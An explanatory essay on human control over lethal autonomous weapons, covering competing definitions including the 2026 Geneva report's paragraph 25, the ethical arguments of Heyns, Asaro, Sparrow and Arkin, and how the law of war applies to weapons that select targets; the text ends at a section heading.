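# Human control over lethal military AI: what experts and governments argue, propose and have agreed

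## Which weapons and which decisions are at issue?

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a person supervising, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC, which assists victims of war and promotes the law that governs it, warns that the limits on targets and locations are loosening.

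Such weapons have also killed people. In 2024 a swarm of ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. These were probably the first such deaths, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). People had chosen the area, and AI identified the targets inside it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker.

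People in many fields argue about how far this should go. International lawyers dispute whether existing rules already require a human decision. Military officers and defence officials write the procedures for using weapons and are responsible for the results. AI scientists describe what the software can and cannot do reliably, and the companies that build it decide whether to set terms for their military customers. Religious leaders and philosophers ask whether a machine should ever be allowed to take a life. Humanitarian organisations and campaigners press for a treaty, and diplomats must find wording that rival governments will accept.

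Diplomats do most of this work in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with a general framework and separate protocols for particular types of weapon. The Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament notes in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the CCW has 128 member states, including all the major military powers. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Any member state can take part, and non-member states, international organisations and campaign groups can attend. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others want. In 2021 the delegations could not even agree on how to report their discussions, as Digital Watch records in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. But on 4 September 2026 they adopted a report, and its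 paragraph 25 describes the weapons under discussion.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to stop rocket fire from behind enemy lines. Its political leaders and commanders have already decided which kinds of target its forces may consider. For targets that turn up during an operation, NATO forces then follow seven steps in sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes this sequence in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

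A surveillance drone films a road, and an analyst notices a truck with what look like launch tubes on its back (find). Image-recognition software can do this instead, and can search far more footage than analysts could watch. The analyst works out where the truck is and checks the picture against other intelligence (fix), then keeps the truck in view as it drives off (track). Software can combine radar, radio and video data to locate the truck and follow it.

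In the next step, called "target", a commander decides whether to attack and with which weapon. Three principles of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, apply to this decision. Distinction allows attackers to aim at enemy fighters and military objects but never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. A program can rank the available targets, match each one with a weapon and estimate the blast damage, but lawyers disagree about how much of the legal judgment people may delegate to it.

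The crew then confirms that the vehicle in its sights is the one the commander approved, and fires (engage). Software can take over this step too. It compares what the weapon's sensors detect with a target profile, a stored pattern such as the heat and shape of a launcher, and releases the weapon if the match is close enough. Afterwards, people or programs gather any intelligence they can from the strike (exploit). They also compare images from before and after the strike to judge whether the launcher is out of action and who else was hit (assess).

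Sari concludes from this sequence that choosing a target is a gradual narrowing of possibilities, with no single moment that counts as "the decision", a point that much of the public argument misses. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, people choose the category of target, build the profile and set how confident a match must be. They hand over the last step, from the category to the particular object. That step matters a good deal because, even though rocket launchers are lawful targets, the weapon must still identify whether the object on the road is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

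### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about military AI often sort systems by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing and shooting. With a person *in* the loop, the system waits for approval before each attack. With a person *on* the loop, it attacks by itself while somebody watches and can call off the attack. With the person *out* of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody can intervene.

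Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are handy but measure control poorly, because they describe only the moment of engagement and leave out what people did, or failed to do, in the earlier steps. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike, and sees only a box around a blurred shape and a confidence score, is in the loop. A crew might send a radar-hunting munition over a stretch of open sea for half an hour, knowing that the only radars there belong to enemy warships. The crew is out of the loop once the munition has left, yet it has a far better idea than the officer of what the weapon will hit and has done more to determine it.

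A person on the loop can have just as little control. If a missile will reach a ship in a few seconds, the sailor supervising the ship's defensive gun can veto its use in principle but has hardly any time to do so. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that teaming people with machines would not by itself be enough to prevent unintended harm, because autonomous weapons may behave unpredictably. How much control a person has depends on what they understand about the system and the surroundings, how much time they have, and whether a refusal would take effect.

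### Weapons that select and programs that propose

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar switches off, it breaks off the attack. The people who build and launch the Harpy decide that hostile radars are fair targets and compile the library, but the weapon selects which radar to destroy.

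A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action, and a person formally decides. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that the Israeli military had used such a system, Lavender, to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, whom officers could then approve as targets. The military described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support tools by their ability to select a target without human intervention. This also distinguishes them from ordinary guided missiles, which fly to a target that somebody has already picked. In theory the distinction is clear, and it makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon and Lavender a decision-support tool, however quickly an officer approves the names. A debate confined to autonomous weapons can therefore leave out much of the military AI now in use.

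### Three definitions

Under the ICRC's definition, as presented in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Peys, 2025), a person activates the weapon, which then "self-initiates strikes" in response to what its sensors detect and on the basis of a generalised target profile. The user therefore neither chooses nor knows the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

The US Department of Defense has a shorter test in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. A weapon counts as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" with no more human input after activation, according to the wording quoted in Wikipedia's *Lethal autonomous weapon*. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (a human "on the loop"). Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are classed as semi-autonomous. These terms are disputed even in Washington.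 Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update as the Pentagon pushes to put AI in its weapons.

Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report is the most detailed of the three. Under this paragraph, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with "technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

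Under sub-paragraph (a), a system still counts as autonomous if people have fixed only a set of potential targets or the features of such targets, but not if they have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that he read this phrase to mean a group that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. A class of objects from which the system selects would not qualify.

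Three days earlier, Norway had said that enemy tanks moving in convoy down a particular road are a specific group, but that enemy soldiers A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield are not (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Other delegations had doubts about the exclusion itself. Bangladesh feared that "specific group" would leave a system free to choose individuals within the group, according to the United Nations transcript for 31 August. Ireland called the sentence a loophole, arguing that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels.

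One proposed remedy was to exclude a weapon from the definition of autonomous weapons only if its users had also determined when it would engage a target. China objected that armies have had passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can know beforehand when one will go off. The change would have classified many simple devices as autonomous weapons.

### What paragraph 25 leaves open

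In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of the paragraph a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to narrow it. The wording then changed in the final week. Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!, thinks the final wording settles less than it seems to.

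Sari's first worry is the phrase "operating together". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), one of the chair's successive drafts, had described a "functionally integrated" combination, which Sari reads as covering only the parts a weapon needs to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may classify it and the nearest drone may attack it. All three may be different the next time, so under this wording nobody can be sure in advance which collection of equipment is the weapon.

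The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but their statements on 1 September suggest otherwise. Israel welcomed the change because "functionally integrated" had seemed ambiguous and potentially too broad. South Africa welcomed it because the new phrase would cover functions that a weapon performs as part of a wider set of systems. The two states apparently supported the change for opposite reasons, which is fairly good evidence for Sari's suspicion that the group reached consensus on the wording without agreeing on what it meant.

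Sari's other concern is the chair's statement that what matters is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. He argues that, taken literally, this could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it might contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to put equipment that is not itself a weapon through the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari says it is unclear whether anybody intended this breadth, but he does not call it a mistake.

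A further difficulty is that the main sentence of paragraph 25 is about what a system can do, while the exclusion in sub-paragraph (a) is about what people did on a given occasion. The tests below illustrate this.

### A gun, a munition and a program

Applied to three real kinds of system, the wording of the definitions gives these answers:

| System | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
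| Air-defence gun with an automatic mode | Autonomous when it fires in that mode | Autonomous, even under supervision | Autonomous if it is capable of killing |
| Loitering munition (Harpy) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless its users picked the particular radar |
| Target-recommendation program | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous alone; possibly a component |

Many warships carry a gun that can detect an incoming missile by radar, track it and shoot it down before a sailor could react. The gun meets the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon when it is working automatically, with the missile's speed and course as the target profile, but not when a sailor aims and fires it by hand. The American definition, with the word "can", and the Geneva one, with "capable of", seem to cover the gun even when it is fired by hand, because it still has an automatic mode.

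Paragraph 25 also raises the question of lethality. A missile has nobody aboard, so shooting one down normally kills no one. But a gun that can hit a missile can usually hit a crewed aircraft, and sub-paragraph (b) keeps a system within the description even when a particular use kills no one. Greece wanted lethality in the main sentence. Belgium and Denmark objected, and Denmark argued that the rules on weapons in the law of war contain no such criterion. The compromise probably covers the naval gun, though a government that wanted its own gun excluded would have some grounds to argue for that.

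All three definitions treat the Harpy as an autonomous weapon when its crew sends it to look for any hostile radar in an area. They also cover the Bakhmut drones, since people chose a field and left the targets to the software. But if the crew launches the same Harpy at one radar whose position it knows, the munition seems to fall outside the Geneva description under sub-paragraph (a), although the machine is unchanged and could still attack another radar that matched its library. Negotiators who care about capability would still call it an autonomous weapon, while those who care about who chose the target would not. Sari argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that definitions should be based on the division of labour between operator and system. That would at least make clear which question the negotiators have to answer.

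The recommendation program doesn't engage targets, so by itself it falls outside all three definitions. Whether it stays outside them depends on where its output goes. It is a decision-support system if an officer picks a target from its list and orders the strike. But if the list goes straight to a drone that attacks whatever is on it, the program, data link and drone operate together as a system that readily fits paragraph 25. On the literal reading that worries Sari, the program might count as a component even before anyone connects it to the drone, because it is already capable of serving as one.

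## Why do some experts say a machine must never decide to kill?

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to suppose that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and had been proved to save lives on average. Would it still be wrong to let them decide whom to kill? In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) called this an overriding question, because if the answer is yes, no degree of technical competence can make the weapons acceptable. The question also applies to the killing of enemy soldiers, whereas most of the legal worries are about civilians.

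A machine "decides" only in the sense that its software, rather than a human, determines whether to attack a particular person. Heyns warns that autonomy in a weapon has nothing to do with free will.

### A death that nobody considered

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote one of the fullest early versions of the argument from dignity. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, which requires a human being to have made an informed decision about that person's life and the reasons for taking it. A machine can match sensor data to a pattern, but it can't weigh the value of a life. He concludes that a killing initiated by a machine is arbitrary, even if a conscientious soldier would have shot the same person.

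Asaro's main example is the civilian who joins in the fighting and so loses legal protection from attack. ICRC guidance sets three conditions for this. The act must be likely to cause military harm, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected property. It must cause the harm directly, in one causal step. The person must also be acting in support of one side and against another. A man firing a rifle from his doorway may be fighting for a militia or protecting his family from looters, and he is a lawful target only in the first case. An observer has to understand tactics, causes and intentions to tell the difference. Asaro points out that the ICRC calls these conditions guidelines because they are meant to help someone exercise judgment.

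Asaro thinks a future program is unlikely to be able to apply the guidelines, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He compares killing in war with a trial, where the defendant has a right to question the rule and how the court applies it. A program that replaced the judge would take away that right however accurate its verdicts were, and he says no measure of performance should persuade anyone to accept it. Heyns similarly points out that people let machines make line calls in sport but not decide court cases.

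Heyns puts more weight on the person who does the killing. He argues that someone must make the decision and feel the loss of each life, because societies that feel this loss have a reason to avoid war. He also reports the criticism that autonomous weapons are a kind of "mechanized pesticide" that treats people like vermin. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in an ICRC blog post, he called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in policing an "affront to human dignity". The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) concluded that the loss of human dignity, the loss of human agency and the diffusion of moral responsibility might together rule out autonomous weapons that target people. This is close to the ban on such weapons that many governments now propose.

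However, landmines and cruise missiles can't understand what a life is either, and nor can shells that gunners fire at a map reference without knowing who is there. In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that it makes much difference to people under attack whether a pilot or a program selected them. The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey (2018) accepts that the concept of dignity is ambiguous and that other weapons and technologies also compromise it. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons to raise several kinds of objection, not just this one. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* calls it odd to complain that machines would dehumanise war, since war seldom feels humane to those in it.

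Heyns and Asaro have part of an answer. Asaro counts mines and some guided missiles as precursors of autonomous weapons, and Heyns says governments banned landmines partly for the reason he gives. But this doesn't deal with the gunners, who have considered an attack, perhaps carefully, without considering any of the people it will kill. If dignity requires somebody to think about each victim, much ordinary warfare violates it. If it requires only that somebody think about each attack, the Ukrainian crew who chose a field near Bakhmut and launched their drones at it could say they did that. A defender of the argument probably has to say how much consideration is enough. The answer will be a matter of degree, depending on how large the field is, how long the drones search it, and what the crew knows about who is there.

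*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their victims. Official authorisation and routine already weaken attackers' moral restraint, it argues, and the technology would strengthen both effects. Researchers could test this claim, for example by comparing how crews of autonomous and hand-aimed weapons respond to doubtful targets. That is an advantage over the argument about victims' dignity, which is hard to imagine testing by experiment.

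### Programmer, commander, machine

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, another founder of Asaro's committee, made a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible when a weapon kills people. Nobody can be held responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon, he says, so using one is wrong. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender.

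The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they did good work and told the army that the system would sometimes attack the wrong people, the army accepted the risk. Sparrow also considers machines that learn from experience, whose makers cannot predict what they will do. Blaming the makers of such machines would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Heyns adds that blame is hard to assign in practice, because a great many people build such a weapon and probably none of them understands how all its parts interact.

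Officers already take responsibility for shells that go astray. Sparrow thinks it becomes less fair to hold them responsible for a machine's attacks the more the machine selects its own targets, since their orders no longer determine whom it attacks. Officers also answer for their soldiers, who make their own choices, but Heyns explains that this rule applies when the commander knew or should have known that a crime was coming and did nothing, or failed to punish it afterwards. It is unclear how many commanders could understand the software well enough to foresee what it would do. A court can also try the soldier as well as the officer, which it could not do with a machine.

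Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because people would have to be able to punish it, and it cannot suffer. *Robots and Respect*, a later paper by Sparrow, contrasts two meanings of "autonomous". In the minimal one, a machine does something significant without direct human oversight. In the most demanding one, it has free will and is responsible for its own acts. The responsibility gap lies between the two, where machines are independent enough to escape the control of the people around them but cannot be blamed themselves.

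The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that Sparrow asks the wrong question. Engineers build bridges, and regulators approve medicines, knowing that a few will fail and kill someone. If a medicine meets a reasonable safety standard and a patient still dies, there may be nobody to blame, yet nobody has acted unjustly. If it falls short of the standard, the blame lies with whoever made it badly, approved it wrongly or used it outside its limits. Simpson and Müller would judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, and in particular whether it puts civilians in more danger than soldiers would. They infer that governments have a duty to regulate how such weapons are designed and made.

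This is a good reply, but it assumes that someone can measure the failure rate. A bridge stays in one place and does not face an adversary. Paul Scharre, in an article he wrote while working at the Pentagon and which Asaro quotes, says an autonomous weapon in war would face enemies who adapt, broken communications, civilians, cyberattacks and malfunctions. A failure rate measured on a test range may therefore be a poor guide to how the weapon would perform in battle. Supporters of a particular weapon would need to show results from realistic trials against an opponent trying to fool it, and evidence that those results still held after each software update.

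Sparrow's argument also has a weakness, because the responsibility gap may be narrower than it looks. Asaro says that deliberately designing a system without responsible people in it is itself irresponsible. If so, those who design and field such a system are guilty of recklessness, though perhaps not of the particular killing. Heyns says armies could narrow the gap further by naming the responsible person before each use, fitting recording equipment and reviewing the footage of every death. He says a robot's digital trail might even make an inquiry easier than it is with soldiers. Whether criminal courts and the law on state liability could use such records is a legal question, but institutions seem able to close part of the moral gap.

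### Mercy and refusal

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell once chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, although the law of war would have allowed it. Orwell later wrote that he held his fire partly because of the trousers.

Heyns argues that the law sets only a minimum, and that human soldiers sometimes show more mercy than it requires. An army could program a machine to always meet that minimum, but the machine could not exceed it. If such machines replaced soldiers, the acts of "grace and compassion" that people bring to war would disappear. Heyns fears that this would mean giving up hope for a better world.

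One objection is that soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to be cruel. Heyns himself says that robots do not act out of revenge or panic, do not rape, and would not torture civilians unless somebody programmed them to. To judge whether mercy or cruelty matters more, we would need to know how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill and how often they kill or abuse people they should have spared. Armies investigate some abuses, but hardly anyone records when a soldier decides not to fire. An army could also build some restraint into a machine, for instance by letting it fire only when fired upon or by having it disarm people instead of killing them, which could spare lives even though it wouldn't be compassion.

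A soldier's power to refuse an order is harder to replace. Heyns mentions that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups, and he worries that governments could use them to suppress demonstrations and terrorise their own people. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd now needs many people to obey, and some may refuse. Engineers could program the weapons to reject unlawful orders, but the ruler's officials would control the program, so a more capable machine would only carry out their instructions better. Sceptics can fairly say that tyrants have seldom lacked obedient troops. Even so, this objection seems stronger than the one about mercy, because it doesn't depend on soldiers often being kind, only on rulers being unsure that they will obey.

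### The case for a soldier without fear

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin disagrees with the critics and argues that machines could behave better in battle than human soldiers. People in battle are frightened, angry, tired and grieving for their friends, and some commit crimes. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, which Arkin cites, about one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or damaging their property without need, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A machine has none of these emotions. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait before firing. A soldier who meets an unknown figure in a doorway may shoot first to be safe, but a robot can move closer and fire only if the figure does.

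Arkin proposed a component called an "ethical governor" to keep the machine within the law. As Asaro describes it, programmers translate the law of war into constraints, then add the rules of engagement and the commander's orders for the mission. Before the weapon acts, the governor checks whether any constraint prohibits the action, and blocks it if so. Arkin measures the machine against the conduct of the soldiers who would otherwise be there, not against perfection. Heyns concedes that this "is not always a very high standard". If the machine wrongly kills fewer people than they would, insisting on a human decision means accepting extra deaths for the sake of a principle. Heyns notes that some writers go further and suggest a duty to use such machines, much as human rights groups have argued that armies with precision bombs should use them instead of cruder ones.

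The US government made a broader case in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva group, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper described five ways autonomy could reduce harm to civilians: munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better information about where civilians are, better estimates of what a strike will do, more accurate automated targeting, and less need for troops to fire immediately in self-defence.

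Asaro has two answers to claims of this kind. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, and so removes much of the fear, without automating the decision to kill. And if a program could tell civilians from fighters better than people can, an army could use it to advise the person who makes the decision. This second answer works well against most of the American list. A mine that deactivates itself and a program that estimates blast damage can both save civilians while people choose every target. The answer works less well when an enemy has jammed the radio link or a missile is seconds away, because the person has no means or no time to take advice. People will also sometimes wrongly overrule a program that is more accurate than they are. Asaro seems prepared to accept those mistakes, since he wants human review of any automated process, even one that measurably outperforms people.

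To support Arkin's claim, a study would have to compare soldiers and machines in the same situations and count the wrongful attacks by each. The situations should include those Heyns expects to be difficult, such as a wounded man who can no longer fight, a unit that is surrendering, or a civilian holding a large piece of metal. High scores at recognising objects in photographs would not be enough. Heyns thought in 2013 that whether a weapon could comply with the law would depend on the case. One set only to return fire on a conventional battlefield might comply, while one looking for fighters in plain clothes might not. The American paper lacks evidence on whether removing the person would save more civilians than using the same sensors and software with a person still deciding.

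Heyns argues that governments go to war less readily because their citizens dislike dying and killing. If a government can send machines to fight in place of its citizens, it may go to war more often, and total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. Trials of individual weapons could not test this. The evidence would have to come from how states behave once they have the weapons, and by then, Heyns says, powerful interests may resist giving them up.

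### Pope Leo XIV

The Catholic Church agrees with the critics, and Pope Leo XIV has made the subject a priority. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, he wrote that people must not leave decisions about lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that such decisions must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), the encyclical builds on a position the Church has held for years.

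Leo XIV returned to the subject in a speech on 30 October. The Associated Press, in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), described his audience as AI researchers and experts. The reasons he gave, in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)* (2026), resemble those of the philosophers. Quoting the encyclical, he said that artificial intelligences have no experiences and no body, and do not know from the inside what love or responsibility is. He called machines tools, not persons, and rejected proposals to give them legal personality because this would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing an entity without a face. Sparrow had concluded that blaming the machine made no sense, but Leo is concerned that somebody might try it anyway and that the humans involved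 would escape blame.

He also said that certain decisions must never be delegated. His examples were a person whose name is put on a list of suspects and a person whose details are entered in a border-control database, each of whom risks being reduced to a piece of data. His argument applies to decision-support systems such as Lavender that mark people as suspected militants, as well as to autonomous weapons.

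The wording of Pope Leo's standard varies between languages. In the Vatican's Italian text, decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to effective, informed and responsible *controllo umano*. The English version, quoted in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), has "human oversight". *Controllo* can mean either checking or control, and a person can do one without the other, as with the sailor supervising a ship's automatic gun. The adjectives suggest that the Pope wants more than someone watching a screen. He said more plainly that AI must be "disarmed", and he encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

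Secular leaders have used similar language. Silverman reports that in August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they defined as the autonomous targeting of humans by machines.

### What better machines would change

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue first that a machine could make mistakes, such as taking a farmer for a gunman. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* advises campaigners not to make this their main argument, because engineers may one day fix the problem. It recommends arguing instead that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, a principle less open to "technological fixes".

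Better technology could resolve the objection that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, at least in some settings. It could also weaken the argument about responsibility if engineers made the weapons more predictable and recorded what they did, although governments would still have to decide who is responsible for the recorded actions. Arkin's claim depends on the same progress, so improvements that weaken these objections would also strengthen it.

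Perfect accuracy would not weaken Asaro's argument, because he denies that accuracy can replace human judgment. Somebody who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths will not see what he is objecting to. The two sides disagree about what makes a killing wrong, and weapons trials cannot settle that. The worry about refusal doesn't depend on accuracy either, because it is about who controls the machines. Heyns's fear that wars will become easier to start grows with every improvement, because a government has most reason to send machines to war when they are cheap, reliable and unlikely to embarrass it.

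## Does the law of war already require a human decision?

The treaties that govern war do not explicitly require a person to choose each target. Most of their drafters assumed that soldiers would do so, with mines the main exception. Lawyers therefore have to work out how rules written for human attackers apply to a commander who launches a weapon and lets its software make the final choice of target.

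Suppose such a commander faces enemy infantry in a line of trees, with no civilians in sight. She launches a loitering munition that will circle for thirty minutes and attack anyone whose shape and movements match its profile of an armed soldier. At launch, every man in the trees is a lawful target. Twelve minutes later, one of them puts down his rifle and raises his hands, and the munition kills him.

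By surrendering, he became *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, like a soldier who is unconscious or too badly wounded to defend himself. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks, protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. A rifleman who saw the raised hands and fired anyway would commit a war crime. But nobody on the commander's side saw him surrender, and she had made her last decision twelve minutes earlier.

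### What a machine could apply

The principle of distinction protects soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, as well as civilians. In its position paper of December 2025, the ICRC doubts that a weapon could reliably apply the principle to people. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave his arms in pain or move towards the enemy to get help. To a sensor, a soldier putting down his weapon and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire.

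Some objects are easier to classify in advance. A tank, a military radar or a warship is a military objective by nature and will probably still be one when the weapon finds it. But a truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they are using it, and a weapon searching for such trucks could easily hit a similar one full of fleeing civilians.

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught international law at the US Naval War College, defended autonomous weapons against doubts of this kind. They pointed out that people misjudge targets too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. They also argued that a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians can still be lawful where there are no civilians, for example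 against a tank formation in a remote desert.

That is a good argument about civilians, but it doesn't address soldiers who try to surrender. A commander can find places without civilians, but somebody may surrender wherever there are enemy soldiers.

Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a weapon could be programmed to calculate doubt. If its sensors detected a figure the size of a child, the probability that the figure was a fighter would fall, and if the figure fired a gun, it would rise. Above a set level of doubt, the weapon would hold its fire. As a rule of thumb, they ask whether a reasonable human attacker with the same information would shoot. They were writing about doubt over whether someone is a civilian, but the test also works for surrender. If the munition's camera showed a man with empty, raised hands, a reasonable soldier watching the picture would hold fire. Scholars disagree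 about whether software will ever pass such tests. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller call the two camps "techno-pessimists" and "techno-optimists".

Proportionality is harder to automate. Software can use distances, building materials and probabilities to estimate how many civilians a blast will hurt. It is much worse at judging military advantage, which varies with the state of the war. For example, destroying a command post matters more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher propose that a person set a limit beforehand, such as one civilian death to destroy one tank during intense fighting, and that the commander not use the weapon when that limit would be wrong.

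The soldier's surrender changes this calculation even though he doesn't count as a civilian in it. If a farmer is hiding a few metres from him, an attack that might have been proportionate a minute earlier now has no lawful advantage to weigh against the farmer's life. A limit that a programmer fixed in advance would not account for this unless the weapon recognised the surrender.

The duty to take precautions bears most directly on the commander. Besides verifying the target, she must choose the weapon and tactics likely to harm civilians least, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. If nobody is watching the attack, nobody can notice that the target is unlawful. But the ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse her from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If she could have sent a drone with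 a pilot watching its camera, the law may have required her to send that instead.

Schmitt and Thurnher largely agree about civilians. On their reading, an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job with less civilian harm and no significant extra risk to the mission or the operator. They add that the rule can also favour autonomous weapons. If the autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians, a ban would leave an army free to use the human-controlled one, and more civilians would die.

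### When does the attack begin?

Much of the legal disagreement is about what counts as an "attack". The ICRC argues that each strike on a person or object an autonomous weapon selects is an attack, and that it begins when somebody activates the weapon. People must assess whether an attack is lawful, and activation is their last chance to do so. The rules on landmines likewise apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

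So when the commander launches the munition, she must be satisfied that any strike it makes will be lawful, whoever triggers it, and wherever in the area and whenever it happens. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee, and soldiers under attack often surrender or are too badly hurt to fight on. If the weapon cannot recognise surrender, she could hardly be sure that its strikes would stay lawful for thirty minutes over a line of trees. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

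Using such weapons in swarms or in large numbers might also violate the ban on denying quarter, that is, on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC (2026) repeated this warning in August and added that anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably fail the human rights standard for policing, which allows police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

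As the ICRC reads the law, a human judgment must cover every possible strike, but a person doesn't have to choose each target. A ship's crew may switch on a gun that shoots down missiles, for example, because they can judge in advance that anything matching its target profile will be a missile. The ICRC derives its limits on types of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians from this requirement. For weapons that attack people, it calls compliance "difficult if not impossible" and asks governments for a new treaty to ban them, which suggests that it doesn't think existing law clearly bans them.

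The United States takes a different view of what counts as an attack. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), its working paper for the Geneva group, argues that activating a weapon might not be an "attack" at all, and that one firing might be only part of an attack. On this view, a commander may activate a weapon without knowing which targets it will select. She respects distinction if she intends the weapon to hit military objectives and it does so reliably enough, and proportionality if the expected risk to civilians from activating it isn't excessive. She must still take feasible precautions, such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms.

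They compare autonomous weapons to anti-tank mines, which soldiers may lawfully lay in a mountain pass without knowing which tank will set them off. This is a fair precedent for a weapon that searches for tanks or radars, but a poor one for the munition over the trees. Most governments have banned mines that a person sets off, while anti-tank mines remain legal, and the ICRC cites this difference as a reason for stricter rules on weapons that target people.

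### Can the judgment come earlier?

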